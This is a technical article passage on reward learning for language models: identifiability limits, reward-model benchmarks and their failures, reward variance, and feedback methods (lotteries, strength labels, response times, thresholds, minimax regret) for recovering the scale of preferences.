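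Suppose a person can take a direct route for a reward of 1 or a detour that gives 0 and then 1.5, which is worth 1.35 at the person's discount factor of 0.9. From the person's occasional mistakes, the learner infers that the detour is better by 0.35, but it assumes a discount factor of 0.91. Any detour rewards x and y with x + 0.91y = 1.35 then fit the data, including x = −89.65 and y = 100. A learner that also plans with 0.91 would still take the detour. But at the correct discount factor, these rewards are worth only −89.65 + 90 = 0.35, so anyone who plans with them would wrongly take the direct route.

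Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any two different discount factors, however close, as long as the agent's actions have some effect. A learned reward can then fit the data perfectly and still be a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from the true reward, where 1 means opposite rankings. The theorem applies to every model of behaviour that potential shaping does not affect, including perfect planning and the standard models of noisy planning.

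They prove the same for a slightly wrong model of the environment. In their example, an agent on a grid slips, so a move to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for all three results. Another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. For moves to the left, each reward uses the same values with the signs reversed, so the two are indistinguishable while the agent slips. Once the agent moves reliably, the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

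Small errors in the observed behaviour can be as damaging, because a very weak preference and its exact opposite both produce almost random behaviour, and a learner can mistake one for the other. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not help, because shaping can make a reward large without making the preference stronger. A wrong assumption about how noisy the demonstrator is does no harm in these models, because it only rescales the learned reward.

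### Worst cases and typical ones

These theorems all concern what a learning method cannot rule out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that, under their definition, a single bad pair of rewards makes a method not robust, even if nearly all other pairs are harmless. The theorems therefore don't give the probability that a particular method, trained on particular data, will learn a bad reward.

In the detour example, whether the choice reverses can depend on the range of rewards the learning method allows. The wrong discount factor reverses the choice only if the learned reward is below about −30 at the start of the detour and above 35 at the end, although the person's real rewards were 0 and 1.5. If the learner restricts all rewards to between −10 and 10, every reward that fits still makes the detour better by at least 0.25 at the correct discount factor. Such a restriction helps only if the true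 reward satisfies it, which Skalse and Abate warn is not easy to ensure.

Many errors never change a decision. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) divides situations by the gap in true reward between the best action and the next best. There is no regret wherever the learned reward still ranks the best action first, which is guaranteed if every error is smaller than half the gap. An analysis of typical cases must therefore account for how often gaps are small, as well as how large the errors are.

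The experiments don't show how common the bad cases are either. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to defeat their own measure, and three of Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks came from earlier research on rewards that fail. Both rewards that Gleave and colleagues learned from labels and comparisons led to nearly optimal behaviour, but they were trained on artificial feedback generated from the true reward. Skalse and Abate cite simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan of learning rewards from demonstrations. In these, a wrong model of human behaviour could cause large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

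## What do tests of reward models in use show?

Developers of language models have no access to the true reward, so they usually test a reward model by how often it picks the better of two responses, as judged by human votes or an answer key. On RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, the best models get about 95 per cent of pairs right. Accuracy is lower on other benchmarks. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists a reward model with 70 billion parameters that scores 95.1 per cent on RewardBench, 70.2 on JudgeBench and 54.0 (against 50 for random guessing) on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether length and style mislead the model.

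### What accuracy leaves out

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by including three bad responses with each good one, so guessing scores only 25 per cent. Most of the 1,865 prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. The best model listed averages 84.1 per cent overall, but only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

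Accuracy depends only on how a model ranks responses to the same prompt. A model that had learned the squares of the programmer's utilities would therefore score 100 per cent, and so would one that understated the stakes of a medical prompt by a factor of 1,000.

One part of RewardBench 2, with 102 prompts, tests the sizes of the gaps between scores. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A reward model gets credit for scoring all seven above the wrong answers and for keeping the gaps among them smaller than the gap between right and wrong. The test compares answers only within a single prompt, and it checks which gap is larger but not the ratio between them.

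Errors between prompts can be much larger than errors within them. In the experiment on pooled selection, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated how far each reward model's selection fell short of the best possible one. Taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others accounted for 0.36 to 0.48 points of the shortfall on the 0-to-4 scale. Ranking responses wrongly within prompts, the only error that accuracy measures, accounted for 0.04 to 0.06 points. Some of the shortfall is noise, because only one person rated each response.

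### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling well. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each question from seven tests and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. A high correlation is unsurprising because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores.

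The link is weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with PPO, using 17 reward models. The least accurate reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 all led to similar performance. When the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even a reward model with a top benchmark score often brought no improvement.

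Earlier work also raised doubts about accuracy as a measure of reward models. In 2024, Wen and colleagues examined whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the training prompts, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the weak correlation.

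Some newer tests predict training results better. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The correlation with performance after training was 0.37 for accuracy alone and 0.95 for a score that also checks the reasons. But the models' accuracy ranged only from 73 to 76 per cent, which is too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict both best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

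### Why a perfectly accurate reward can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies one reason why accuracy is not enough. Suppose a language model produces responses A and B almost half the time each, and C almost never. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. A reward model that scores them 1, 0.99 and −1 ranks them perfectly but barely separates A from B, the two responses the language model nearly always produces.

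Reinforcement learning adjusts a number for each response, its logit, which determines the response's probability. In the simplest case, without a KL penalty, the logit of response y changes at the rate

π(y) · [r(y) − average reward of the policy].

A's initial rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 under the true reward and 0.5 × (1 − 0.995) = 0.0025 under the learned one, a hundred times slower. C's score differs greatly from the average, but C is too rare to contribute much.

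Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Their argument has three steps:

1. If the variance is low, the bracket is close to zero for every likely response, and π(y) is close to zero for the rest. The whole update is therefore small.
2. The update could still grow quickly once training starts. They rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too.
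3. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount must therefore grow at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial variance averaged over prompts. This applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.

If V falls to a thousandth, for example, this minimum time becomes ten times as long.

A language model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on several rewards, all normalised to the same scale, to test the theory. Some reward models learned from comparisons of the policy's own responses, some from comparisons of responses in an existing data set, and some from a mixture. Another reward kept the true order of the responses but compressed the gaps between their scores.

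| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the data set's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the data set's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

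Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain.

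The theorem concerns the speed of learning, not which policy is best. Compressing the gaps leaves A as the best response, so the optimal policy stays the same without a KL penalty. In the experiment, training for longer reduced the advantage of the learned rewards, because the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. With a KL penalty at a fixed β, compressed gaps also change the best policy, but that is the separate problem of a wrong scale. Speed still matters in practice because developers usually stop training after a few passes.

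Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model may clearly separate the responses of one language model but not those of another. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to the next. High variance alone did not make a reward model the best. One inaccurate reward model had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it did not produce the largest gains in the true reward.

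### Errors that speed up learning

Shang and colleagues show that a wrong score can even help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 19 per cent, and the rest are bad, with a reward of −1. By the formula above, the mediocre response's logit initially rises about 17 times as fast as the best one's. The policy then concentrates on the mediocre response and may take a very long time to shift away from it. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, that response's logit falls slightly and the best response's logit rises from the start.

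Partial credit can cause the same problem. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to meet two constraints on its answers, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier to meet at first, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both, though partial credit sometimes worked better.

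They also adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are unlikely to harm training. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one but still scores the bad one below the policy's current average, training will usually make the bad response less likely. The adjusted measure typically predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain also stayed below 0.4.

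### The same answer in different words

Utility theory assigns numbers to outcomes, but a reward model assigns them to text. Two texts that describe the same outcome should get the same number, a requirement called description invariance. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1986 that people often violate it, for example by choosing differently between medical treatments when they read survival rates instead of death rates.

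*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models by changing RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing them or adding typing errors or extra quotation marks. Because such changes can make a response slightly worse, most of the tests altered both responses in a pair in the same way and checked whether the model still ranked them in the same order.

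Accuracy fell for all types of model, sometimes to below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent in one case, which suggests that the model had partly relied on the format. After 18 of the 28 changes, the model that had been the most accurate of the seven ordinary reward models no longer ranked first.

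Wu and colleagues then tried to repair the problem. For a response y with a human rating s, and an automatic paraphrase ỹ, they trained a reward model to minimise

[r(x, y) − s]² + α · [r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)]².

The second term penalises the model for scoring the two versions differently, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares this model with a standard one trained without the second term. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the standard model lost from paraphrasing alone.

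| Questions | Standard, original / changed | Repaired, original / changed | Standard, loss from paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 82.6% | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 66.4% / 57.7% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 78.9% / 73.1% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 84.9% / 69.1% | 4.9 |

Paraphrasing alone does less damage than the full set of changes, except on safety questions. Many of the other changes are tricks, such as labelling each line of the correct program "bad". The repair roughly halved the total loss on chat questions but made the model less accurate on all the original questions. The repair used only paraphrases for training, but it mainly reduced the loss from other changes. The loss from paraphrasing hardly changed on difficult chat questions and rose slightly on reasoning.

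The repaired model also led to better answers. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, and in another experiment they trained a language model on the chosen responses. A larger language model, acting as judge, preferred the repaired model's results in up to 59 per cent of comparisons.

Some changes barely affected accuracy but still altered the scores drastically, which can change a KL-penalised policy.

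### Do score gaps match strength of preference?

Few studies directly test whether the gaps between a reward model's scores match how strongly people prefer one response to another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also points out that average raw gaps cannot be compared across reward models, because the scale of the scores depends on the training objective.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the gap in score between two responses to the same prompt with how much several annotators agreed about them. They converted each gap into the probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring response. If most annotators call a pair a tie, this probability should be close to 50 per cent.

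| Reward model | Annotators agree on a preference | Most annotators call it a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a public model | 84% | 76% |
| Trained on majority votes | 79% | 66% |
| Trained on every annotator's vote | 67% | 58% |

When annotators disagreed about which response was better, the reward models typically predicted gaps between the two responses' scores similar to those for pairs with high agreement. The gaps were smaller for ties, so they contain some information about strength of preference, but they were still too large. A model trained to predict ratings on a five-point scale gave average gaps of 1.57 for agreement, 1.22 for disagreement and 0.86 for ties. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores. These models were better at telling disagreement from agreement, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

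Agreement among annotators is only indirect evidence of strength, because everyone may slightly prefer the same response.

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared how often people and a reward model would prefer one language model's answers to another's. They derived the human rate from Chatbot Arena's ratings and the other rate from the reward model's scores. To calculate the mismatch, they divided the difference between the two rates by the human rate or one minus that rate, whichever was larger. For example, if people chose each language model half the time but the scores implied 82 per cent for one of them, the mismatch would be 0.64.

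For one pair of language models, the mismatch ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across five reward models. The researchers chose this pair because its mismatch was the highest, so these figures do not show the typical error. To match the human rate, they then added a constant to all the overrated model's scores and retrained the reward models on the corrected comparisons. The most biased reward model gained 5.2 points on the chat part of RM-Bench, while the least biased one hardly changed. This method corrects an average bias towards one model's answers, but it does not test the gap on each prompt.

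Developers also use "calibration" to mean that a reward model is more likely to rank a pair correctly when the gap between its scores is larger. Peng and colleagues found that this relationship was strong for WildReward, which they trained on users' reactions in 186,000 real exchanges. But a reward model can assign a high probability to one spelling being correct even when the difference is unimportant.

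There is even less evidence across prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and compared the scores with their ranks. The relationship differed from prompt to prompt, but equally spaced ranks don't measure true value either. Peng and colleagues found that WildReward's scores were better than other reward models' scores at predicting whether users would react positively, even across different prompts. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test of pooled selection, however, the responses WildReward selected had an average rating of 3.24, which was within the range for the six other reward models.

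These tests use reactions or ratings, not judgments of how much one improvement matters compared with another. Whitfill and Slocum collected payment data, which is closer to such judgments, but they compared it with the implicit rewards of DPO, not with the scores of a separate reward model.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring the sizes of the gaps separately from their order, by correlating the absolute sizes of the true and learned gaps. The programmer's utilities have gaps of 4, 6 and 10, and their squares have corresponding gaps of 64, 36 and 100. The correlation is 0.71, although the accuracy is 100 per cent. Calculating the correlation exactly requires the true utilities, which real preference data generally do not contain.

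## What feedback recovers the missing information?

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not reliably reveal how much one prompt matters relative to another. When nearly all judges agree, the comparisons also provide little information about the ratios of the gaps between those responses. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected are one way to get both kinds of information. Developers can also ask people about lotteries, strength of preference or a fixed standard of quality, or record how long each choice takes. Every method depends on an assumption about how people answer.

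### Asking about lotteries

The most direct way to measure a ratio of utility differences is to find the indifference probability. Health economists do this with the standard gamble. They offer someone a choice between a middling outcome for certain and a lottery between a better and a worse outcome, and vary the chance of the better outcome until the person is indifferent. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives the example of someone who is indifferent between ill health and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of full health and a 20 per cent chance of death. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, ill health has a utility of 0.8 for this person.

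Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, used a series of four choices, because choices give more consistent results than asking for the probability outright. If each question halves the remaining range, the programmer's answers about the patch and the rewrite would be as follows:

| Chance that the rewrite succeeds | Programmer's choice | Utility of the patch lies between |
|---|---|---|
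| 50% | patch | 0.5 and 1 |
| 75% | rewrite | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 62.5% | rewrite | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 56.25% | patch | 0.5625 and 0.625 |

After four answers, the estimated utility is close to its true value of 0.6. But each further outcome needs its own four answers, so a judge who has picked the best and worst of ten responses to one prompt would still have to make 32 choices for the other eight.

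Lotteries over responses to one prompt don't determine the relative scales of different prompts, but a lottery that spans two prompts can. Suppose a judge can either have a spelling mistake corrected for certain, worth 0.2, or take a chance p of having a dangerous medical error corrected, worth 100. The judge is indifferent when p is 0.2/100, or 0.2 per cent. This probability is the ratio of the two values, which ordinary comparisons don't provide. But few people can tell whether they would be indifferent at 0.2 or at 2 per cent, and confusing the two makes the ratio wrong by a factor of ten. Gambles over money can also involve small probabilities. The 15 participants in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) answered standard gambles with prizes of up to €5,000. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount would be indifferent between a sure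 €30 and a 0.6 per cent chance of €5,000.

Many people find even ordinary gambles hard. In *Utilities of the Post-anesthesia State derived by the Standard Gamble method*, almost 20 per cent of those who agreed to take part could not complete a screening test, and the researchers took this as a sign that these people did not fully understand the exercise. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes an earlier attempt to run the gamble by post, which researchers judged infeasible because many patients had trouble understanding the task.

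People who do understand the task may still not answer by expected utility. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, losses weigh more than gains of the same size, and people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If the certain outcome is the reference point, Lipman and colleagues derive its utility as

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p)],

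where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights a person gives to the probabilities of gains and losses, and λ is here the extra weight on losses, not choice precision. Suppose the programmer weights probabilities correctly but counts losses double. The patch's utility is still 0.6, but the programmer is indifferent at 75 per cent, since 0.75/(0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.6. A learner that took the answer at face value would turn down a rewrite with a 70 per cent chance of success, although the rewrite is better by the programmer's utilities.

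Lipman and colleagues measured these effects separately for each of 99 students, in sessions of about 55 minutes. They also valued the same three health states by the time trade-off, which asks how many years of full health are as good as a longer period of ill health. The two methods gave significantly different values for all three states, but the differences were no longer significant after the correction, which suggests that it removed real distortions.

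Whether to correct people's answers is partly a moral question. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, ran standard gambles with 300 people in the UK and did not correct for loss aversion. They point out that policymakers would be making a bold claim if they trusted their own statistical model of voters' preferences over what voters report. Similarly, someone who is averse to losses may want an assistant to take that aversion into account.

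### Asking how much better

Judges can also say whether a response is slightly or much better. To see how such labels could reveal a prompt's scale, return to the earlier example in which judges compare two answers about spelling and two about the dose of a medicine. Write q for the noise scale, which is 1 divided by the judges' precision. If Δ is the true gap between two answers, the log-odds that a judge finds the first better by more than a margin c are

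(Δ − c) / q.

| | Spelling | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| True gap Δ | 1 | 10 |
| Noise scale q | 1 | 10 |
| Judges who find the better answer better at all | 73% | 73% |
| Judges who find it better by more than 5 | 2% | 62% |

Only the second question distinguishes the two prompts. For the dose, raising the margin from 0 to 5 lowers the log-odds from 1 to 0.5, so q = 5/0.5 = 10 and the gap is 10. For spelling, the same increase lowers the log-odds from 1 to −4, so q = 5/5 = 1 and the gap is 1.

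A single comparison with a single margin does not determine both the noise scale and the reward gap. Log-odds of 0.5 at a margin of 5 are consistent with a gap of 10 and a noise scale of 10, but also with a gap of 6 and a noise scale of 2. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a set of comparisons on one prompt fails to determine the scale and the gaps exactly when each response y can be assigned a number h(y) such that the margin of every comparison equals h(preferred response) − h(rejected response). In that case, multiplying the scale by any positive a and replacing each reward r with a·r + (1 − a)·h leaves all the log-odds unchanged.

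For example, suppose judges compare A with B, B with C and A with C. The gaps cancel in the sum

(A over B) + (B over C) − (A over C),

so the same sum of log-odds depends only on the margins and q. If all three margins are 1, it equals −(1 + 1 − 1)/q = −1/q, which gives the scale. If the margins are 1, 2 and 3, it is zero whatever the scale.

The theorem assumes the log-odds are known, but real data sets contain individual labels. It also requires a margin to represent the same amount of reward on every prompt. If judges call an answer "much better" when the difference is large compared with their own uncertainty, the margin becomes c·q and the log-odds become Δ/q − c, so the scale is lost again.

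Khorasani and colleagues checked whether strength labels carry information, using HelpSteer3, a public data set with several annotators per comparison. When all but one of the annotators preferred the same response, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.35 per cent of the time if their preferences were weak and 100 per cent if they were strong. Strong labels are more reproducible, but either a larger gap between the responses or less noise would have this effect, so the result does not settle what the labels measure.

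Existing data sets rarely meet the theorem's condition. Leaving aside comparisons of a response with itself, it holds for 12 of the 22,756 prompts that Khorasani and colleagues used from HelpSteer3 and for none of the 6,765 from HelpSteer2, because most prompts have only one pair of responses. Their training method therefore relies on a network to predict the scales. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, with margins and an adjustment for response length, and used a separate reward model to compare its answers with those of a DPO model.

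| Wins against DPO, ties counted as half | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt scales | 68.00% | 65.31% |
| Same method, constant scale | 62.00% | 56.56% |

The 800-prompt result is more reliable because the researchers used the 400 prompts to select the model. Much of the gain over DPO remains when the scale is held constant, so the margins and the length adjustment also matter. The rest of the gain does not show that the network found the judges' true noise scales. Khorasani and colleagues prove that without the length adjustment, variation in response length alone can make the fitted scales of two prompts differ.

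### Timing the choice

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) recommends a signal that costs almost nothing to collect, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes this precise with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, plus random noise, and the judge chooses when the total reaches ½ or −½. On average, the final total equals the gap times the time taken, so

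gap = average final total / average time.

Response times still help measure the gap between two options when one is almost always chosen. In this model, raising the gap from 5 to 10 moves the choice rate only from 99.3 to 99.995 per cent but halves the average time. Measuring a gap of 10 with a standard error of 0.25 would take roughly 320 timed choices, compared with about 350,000 untimed ones.

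That calculation assumes the model is exactly right and that nothing else takes time. But judges also have to read the responses, and some read faster than others. If a flaw is hard to notice, evidence about it may build up slowly, and a large hidden gap then produces the same choices and times as a small visible one.

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, needs a weaker assumption. It uses only the order of response times within groups where they are comparable, such as the choices of one annotator. It ranks each group's choices from fastest to slowest and places a reference item with a fixed gap of zero last. The reward model then learns gaps that make this ranking probable. At each place in the ranking, the probability that a comparison with gap s comes next is e^s divided by the sum of e^gap over all items not yet ranked.

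Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the reward model gives the fast choice a gap of 1.7 and the slow one a gap of 0.5. The probability of the observed ranking is

[e^1.7/(e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1)] × [e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1)] = 0.42.

If the gaps were swapped, it would be 0.17, so training favours giving the faster choice the larger gap. The Bradley-Terry model would score both assignments equally. ResponseRank reduces to Bradley-Terry when each group has only one comparison, so a developer can mix timed and untimed data.

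A group can contain comparisons from many prompts, and its ranking then helps show which prompt has the larger gap. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine utility up to a positive affine transformation. This utility measures strength of preference and can differ from the utility that governs choices between lotteries.

The first test used artificial data with simulated response times and speeds that differed between groups. ResponseRank recovered the sizes of the gaps better than Bradley-Terry and matched its performance with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. A method that converted times directly into gaps did worse than Bradley-Terry because it ignored the differences in speed.

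On MultiPref, a data set of real judgments from 227 crowdworkers, the results depended on the signal:

- Agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. It matched Bradley-Terry's final accuracy with about 30 per cent fewer pairs.
- Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
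- Response times did not help. The annotators also had to rate strength and write justifications, which may have hidden the link between time and preference.

Agreement takes more labeling to measure than response time, because each pair needs several judgments. It is also a kind of choice rate, so it cannot distinguish a large gap from low noise. RewardBench 2 mostly tests the order of responses, so only the results on artificial data show that ResponseRank estimates the sizes of the gaps better.

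### Rating against fixed standards

Another approach is to ask about one response at a time. The reward model of Fang and colleagues assumes that judgments of each response follow a normal distribution with its own mean reward r and spread s. Comparisons alone cannot determine both values, so Fang and colleagues add two questions with fixed thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, such as whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent.

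Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers of spreads by which the mean exceeds each threshold, which one can read off from the shares of judges who answer yes. Then r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds of 0 and 1, two responses might compare as follows:

| | Acceptable | Excellent | z₁, z₂ | Spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
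| Response A | 84% | 69% | 1, 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Response B | 84% | 50% | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

One threshold would not distinguish them. The two thresholds also give all prompts a common zero and a common unit, provided that judges apply the same standards to every prompt. But judges may mean one thing by "excellent" for a spelling question and another for a medical one, and the rating would then measure quality relative to the prompt instead of what is at stake.

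In their experiments, Fang and colleagues derived the threshold labels from the scores of an existing reward model or of DeepSeek models acting as judges, not from people, and placed the thresholds at fixed percentiles. On RewardBench, a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref got 71.7 per cent of pairs right with Bradley-Terry, 73.2 per cent with means and spreads but no thresholds, and between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent with thresholds. In tests with a smaller model, half of the threshold labels gave most of the benefit. However, the labels also passed on knowledge from other AI systems that the baselines did not get, so the gain may come partly from better information about quality and not only from fixing the scale.

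### Combining sources

The missing information can come from more than one kind of feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources can detect some change to the reward that the other misses, combining them narrows down the reward function more than using either alone, because the function has to fit both.

Within-prompt comparisons and lotteries across prompts complement each other. Suppose there are 100 prompts with ten responses each. Measuring every utility by lotteries would take eight indifference probabilities per prompt and another 99 to link the prompts, or 899 in total. If noisy comparisons already give the ratios within each prompt, only the 99 links are left to measure.

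Adding a source of feedback does not always help. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar things about the reward undetermined in a given environment. For example, demonstrations from the two standard kinds of imperfect decision maker leave the same changes undetected, so combining them adds no information. They suggest collecting data in several environments instead, as in the example where the rewrite had a 50 per cent chance of success in one environment and a 90 per cent chance in another.

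The theorem also assumes that people produce each kind of data in the way the learner expects. If someone exaggerates small probabilities when answering the lottery questions, the combined data may fit no reward function, or only a wrong one.

### Deciding without the missing information

A developer may be able to choose well without finding out which reward is correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, propose keeping every reward function that fits all the feedback. The learner then picks the option x that minimises

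the maximum of loss(R, x) over all reward functions R that fit.

When the option is a policy, the loss is its regret.

Suppose the programmer's rewrite has a 55 per cent chance of success, and the learner knows that a very fast program is worth 10 and a broken one 0. The rewrite then has an expected value of 5.5.

| What the learner knows about the patch | Worst regret of the patch | Worst regret of the rewrite | Choice |
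|---|---|---|---|
| Worth between 0 and 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | rewrite |
| Worth between 5 and 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 | patch |

The second row uses only the first answer from the standard gamble, and that answer is enough to lead to the right choice. The developer can also use the worst-case regret to decide whether to ask more questions. In the first row it is 4.5, which may be too much to risk, and in the second it is 0.5.

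Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated road on which a person, Alice, likes some objects more than others. The learner has to estimate how much more Alice likes always steering right than always steering left. Six pieces of feedback, some demonstrations and some comparisons, leave any difference between −0.62 and 1.02 possible. The learner answers with the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the feedback does not establish which policy Alice prefers. The paper's algorithm handles only this kind of estimate and can't be used directly to train a language model.

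Guarding against the worst case can also make a learner too cautious. Suppose a better rewrite has a 99 per cent chance of success and a 0.01 per cent chance of deleting data, and otherwise breaks the program. The true utility of deleted data is −90, which makes this rewrite worth about 9.9, compared with 6 for the patch. But if the learner knows only that deleted data is worth −10 or less, the rewrite's worst-case regret has no limit, so the learner chooses the patch and gives up 3.9 points. It would make the same choice if it knew a lower limit on that utility, as long as the limit was below about −78,000. Lazzati and Metelli avoid unlimited losses by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1, but such a range needs justification.

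Lazzati and Metelli minimise the worst-case loss because the feedback does not provide a probability for each reward function that fits it. With those probabilities, the learner could minimise the average loss instead, and unlikely reward functions would have little effect.
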